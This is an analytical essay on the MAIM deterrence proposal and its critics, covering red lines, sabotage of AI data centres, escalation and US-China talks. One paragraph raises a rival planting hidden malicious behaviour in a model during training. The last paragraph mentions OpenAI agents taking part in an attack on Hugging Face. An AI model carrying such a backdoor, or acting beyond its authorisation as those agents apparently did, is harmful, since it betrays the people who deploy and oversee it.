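Hendrycks offers the intelligence recursion as an example of a red line. MIRI objects that this is very late to react, because an AI system allowed to write software might be only a short step from one that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Progress towards automated research is also gradual. A model built to be better at programming may also turn out to be better at AI research, and its developer may improve it further after training by giving it new tools. Developers have trouble predicting these gains, and a foreign intelligence agency knows less than they do.

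A leader could exploit this by advancing in small steps, a tactic called salami slicing. Suppose attacking would harm China by 10 units, and the United States automates its research in ten steps that each harm China by 2. No single step does enough harm to justify an attack, although all ten together harm China by 20. If China expected all ten, it would do better to attack at the start. The tactic works if China judges each step separately, or keeps hoping that the latest step will be the last.

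Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive the attack would have to be. Governments can start with a vague threat and clarify it through talks. This is a fair answer to the demand for precision, but a rival might not know that fully automated research had begun until months later, whereas a power cut is easy to recognise once it happens.

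Better monitoring would help, but MIRI considers the plan for obtaining it circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage would make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a state can't tell when to carry out the threat. A state could instead threaten to sabotage any rival that refuses inspections, since anyone can observe a refusal. MIRI thinks states would resist such blackmail. Iraq's case also showed that a government may obstruct inspectors even when it has no weapons programme to hide.

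This dispute depends mostly on how much time would pass between the first detectable signs of a recursion and a decisive lead. David Abecassis, a critic of the proposal, thinks a recursion could take days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja, responding to him and other critics, say most projections put it at months to years. A government that needs two months to confirm what is happening and another month to decide and act could respond in time to a recursion that takes a year, but not to one that takes six weeks.

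MIRI would avoid this problem by moving the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor factories and buildings more easily than research. But the world would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI along with the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier red lines if a recursion proved too fast, so the two sides disagree less about this change than about whether MAIM could work without it.

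### How many sites an attacker must disable

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, criticizes MAIM. Mazarr restates the objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

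Cyberattacks avoid this problem but have their own limits. MIRI notes that developers watch a training run closely and can return to a version saved before any tampering. A worm that destroyed chips, as Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges, would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different companies. Operators could also cut the power if they noticed the worm before it spread to every machine.

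Participants in crisis exercises about AI have often had the United States and China sabotage each other covertly, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. MIRI's analyst had not yet seen an exercise in which even unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or air strikes halted AI development, though the sample was small.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centres, and that protecting all of it would slow a developer down. How much this helps an attacker depends on how many of its sites a project needs to keep going. Suppose a project has 20 sites and an attacker strikes each one once, with an 80% chance of destroying it. The project survives about 37% of the time if it needs at least 5 sites, and about 93% of the time if it needs only 2.

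Whether sabotage could stop a project depends mainly on how few surviving sites could finish a frontier training run. Developers can find out by trying to train models across distant data centres. Wildeford and Delaney expect the work to become less tied to particular buildings, which would favour the defender. The commenter who defended MAIM suggests that states could agree to keep their computing power concentrated, but this would make each state's own projects easier to destroy, so a government would have to value stability very highly to agree.

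A saboteur might need only one successful intrusion if it attacked the owner's trust in a model instead of the hardware. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden malicious behaviour into an American system during training, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use the system for military planning. A false claim would stop working once American engineers could reliably check their models, and research can determine how close they are to being able to do so.

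### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a rival from trying, because the rival loses its project whether it gives up or is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection in their reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence is worth 20 to a state and costs 1 to pursue. If sabotage only ends the project, the state should try whenever its chance of success is above 5%. If failure also brings an attack on its wider economy, causing a loss of 10, the state should try only when its chance is above about 37%.

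The wider threat, to attack assets outside AI, deters much more, but it is deterrence by punishment. MIRI considers this more dangerous than deterrence by denial because such attacks could lead to general war. It also doubts that delay alone would stop a government that believed the prize was permanent security or world domination.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is still useful against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research. It might choose a safer path if its rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous one, an intelligence recursion. If it ignored every warning and demand for inspection, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This claim is weaker than the original one, that no power would dare to bid for dominance, and is easier to defend.

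The potential saboteur also has to fear retaliation. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders could prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. American leaders might also dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff. Delaney mentions China's long record of "final warnings" that had little consequence.

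The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of the pursuit of superintelligence, and regard sabotage as self-defence. They expect opinion to change as more officials understand the danger, arguing that MAD too would have sounded absurd in 1930. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments currently treat training an AI system as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage.

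In the exercise on nuclear command described earlier, most teams that had a cyberweapon used it once they expected the worst. That supports the lower steps of the ladder, though the neighbour had already invaded those teams' country. No comparable evidence exists for physical attacks. The best evidence would be how a nuclear power responded when another nuclear power first seriously sabotaged its AI industry, but that would come too late to help avoid the first crisis.

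### The pressure to strike early

Rehman and colleagues worry most about instability. Each side would study the other's AI research "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and neither could be sure when that research had become dangerous. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could also block every later attack, so rivals who wanted to stop it would have to attack before that point without knowing when it would come.

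A deadline can make a state attack before it has proof that a project is dangerous. Suppose a state loses 10 if it attacks and 30 if it is dominated, and a project it is watching is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. In a month it will know which, and it can then attack a dangerous project that is still within reach. If there is a 30% chance that a dangerous project will be out of reach by then, the average loss from waiting is 8, so the state waits. If that chance is 60%, the average loss is 11 and the state attacks now, although half of such attacks would hit a harmless project. The state does better by attacking now whenever the chance is above 50%.

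Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could lead states to attack too soon, but they say the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM. Russia, for example, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing the leading models or disrupting their development. A known ladder of milder measures would give such a state an alternative to war. Schram's work on hassling, in which low-level attacks can sometimes replace a war, supports this argument.

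Mutual sabotage is the only equilibrium in the simplest of Root's games, which suggests that the problem doesn't depend on anyone adopting MAIM. But a government that adopted it would prepare more ways to attack and leave its own projects more exposed, and its rival would see both. Whether adopting MAIM would calm the rivalry overall depends on how quickly a project could become too well protected to sabotage. If that took years, a state would have time to escalate gradually, but if it took weeks, the state might skip the milder steps because they would use up its only chance to act.

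### Whether to harden AI projects

Most of the critics at RAND want AI projects to be harder to attack. Mazarr argues that MAIM misreads the Cold War. In his view, nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM would make striking first a permanent policy. He proposes hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure instead. Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the Cold War in recommending resilience.

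Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a heavily protected race would be opaque, which would cause panic. In their view, a state that hardened its projects while refusing to be transparent would be showing belligerent intent. They add that hardening is slow and expensive, so a state that tried it would fall behind. The delay would also give a rival that saw the work begin a reason to attack before it was finished.

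Delaney shows that supporting MAIM and supporting a race lead to very different policies. Someone who wanted MAIM to succeed might build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and would deliberately stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. If the goal were for the United States to race, the policy would be to harden its data centres, spread training across many sites and threaten severe retaliation.

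Networks left open to a rival government would also be open to criminals and terrorists. But better security could block the mildest way of narrowing a lead, which is to steal model weights. The commenter who defended MAIM counts such theft as a kind of maiming attack, because it reduces the gap between states without destroying anything. Theft could make bombing less attractive, although Delaney warns that China might lack the chips to make full use of the stolen weights.

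It is not yet settled whether a rival can tell protection against theft from preparation for a bid for dominance, but the signs so far suggest it would struggle to. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw a "hidden agenda" against China in the proposal. One of the three measures the newspaper listed as evidence was better security to stop the theft of model weights. If a rival already sees ordinary security as hostile, it would see moving a data centre underground as more hostile still.

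### The CNAS study and the Chinese reaction

Most of the debate is about China sabotaging an American project. The CNAS study, written by Jacob Stokes and published in August 2026, also considers the reverse. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration. His study assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive. It divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it.

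Sabotage would be most tempting in the second phase. The study warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, the same problem that affects red lines. It therefore recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of the leading systems, and opening diplomatic channels with China. It also says the race could increase the risk of military conflict or disaster.

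At an online event in early September, Stokes said that American agencies should work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against China. The options he discussed ranged from diplomacy and cyber operations to physical strikes on Chinese data centres, according to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. He acknowledged that strikes could lead to all-out war. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, called it extremely reckless to risk war between nuclear powers because a data centre *might* be used for AGI.

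Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, interpreted Stokes as calling for strikes to be considered. The study's summary is milder. Its only recommendation on intervention is an exercise, from which officials could just as well conclude that bombing would be a disaster.

Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers* called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The newspaper pointed to the think tank CNAS's close ties to the American government and suggested that CNAS's ideas could become policy. It also warned that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. A Chinese planner would reasonably take note of the think tank's study, although it doesn't show that the American government plans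 to attack anything.

Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the Global Times, went further, writing that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and respond by attacking American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region and targets in the United States. He also urged China to keep strengthening its nuclear forces. Hu said he was not hoping for war, and that only the prospect of very severe consequences would deter an attack.

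Hu is a commentator and does not speak for the government, but his argument is ordinary deterrence by punishment. It also shows a weakness in the idea of an orderly escalation ladder. American planners might regard a strike on one data centre as a limited step, while China regarded it as the start of a war. The Chinese leaders' view matters most, and they have a reason to keep it uncertain, since doubt about their response may deter an attack.

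### Restraint, agreement and force as a last resort

In Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would begin by formally promising not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather better intelligence on AI, keep up with the other's progress and prepare its society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents.

The plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. Mazarr expects AI to advance faster in some fields than in others, and says that even a brilliant discovery can take years to test and manufacture. If so, no single moment would give one country the power to dominate the other. He concedes that leaders who expected a sudden leap might act dangerously even if they were wrong, but thinks neither government currently sees the competition that way. A widely recognised leap in capability, followed quickly by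 a military advantage, would be strong evidence against his view.

The leading country could also restrain itself and show that it would not use superintelligence to dominate others. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into the rules governing its AI systems that they must never help overthrow a foreign government, and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that American leaders would accept such a strict constraint. China would also need a way to check that the systems followed the rule.

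A promise not to seek dominance is weak evidence if it requires no sacrifice, because a government that did seek dominance would make it too. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that the United States seeks dominance. If the United States would make the promise either way, hearing it leaves China's estimate at 50%. Now suppose the promise requires intrusive inspections, and that 90% of governments that don't seek dominance would accept them, compared with 30% of those that do. If the United States accepted the inspections, China could be 75% confident that the United States was not seeking dominance.

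The Global Times thought Amodei's appeal failed this test. According to ABC Color, the newspaper accused him of wanting to choke China's development first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. It also objected to the ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, and to the campaign against distillation. President Trump had also rejected calls for a slowdown, because he wanted to keep the American lead. A leading country that slows down while holding its rival back may be sincere about safety, but the rival can't tell this from an attempt to stay ahead.

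Restraint on both sides would be more plausible than restraint on one. Delaney points out that if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. If China offered to limit its own projects too, the United States would have more reason to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would help bring about such an agreement, because governments will not rush to build an inspection system without a strong reason. Mazarr thinks threats would encourage secrecy instead. Iran shut inspectors out after it was bombed, which supports his view. But Iran was facing much stronger enemies, and two powers that could each harm the other might bargain differently.

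A treaty could also permit force against those who break it. MIRI recalls that its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium on frontier AI in *Time* magazine in 2023. Under his proposal, the signatories would have to be willing to destroy a forbidden data centre by air strike if a country outside the agreement built one. States would first have agreed on a rule that also bound the enforcers, so an attack would be a last resort for upholding the treaty rather than an act based on one state's judgement about a rival's research.

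A treaty enforced by the threat of force answers several objections to MAIM, especially if it covers large concentrations of chips, which inspectors can count. It still carries the danger of bombing a nuclear power that refuses to sign. The treaty would probably work only if both the United States and China belonged to it and the threat was aimed at weaker countries. Whether both could join depends on how reliably inspectors could find hidden chips. Delaney recommends research on verification whichever side of the debate is right, because it would make an agreement possible without committing anyone to sign one.

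### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The two governments have started much more modestly, with talks. Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and told their officials to set up further talks. 蕃新聞, citing Reuters, reported that the first formal talks on AI safety were planned for mid-September, with AI-directed cyberattacks among the subjects. According to Axios, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, after the two leaders met again. The next exchange was due by November.

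A channel of this kind could help most after an intrusion that nobody ordered, because the American government could explain what had happened before China took it for sabotage. But the American government would first have to know about the intrusion, and OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face. China would also have to believe the explanation. The channel will have shown that it is useful when one government uses it to report an incident that the other has not yet discovered.
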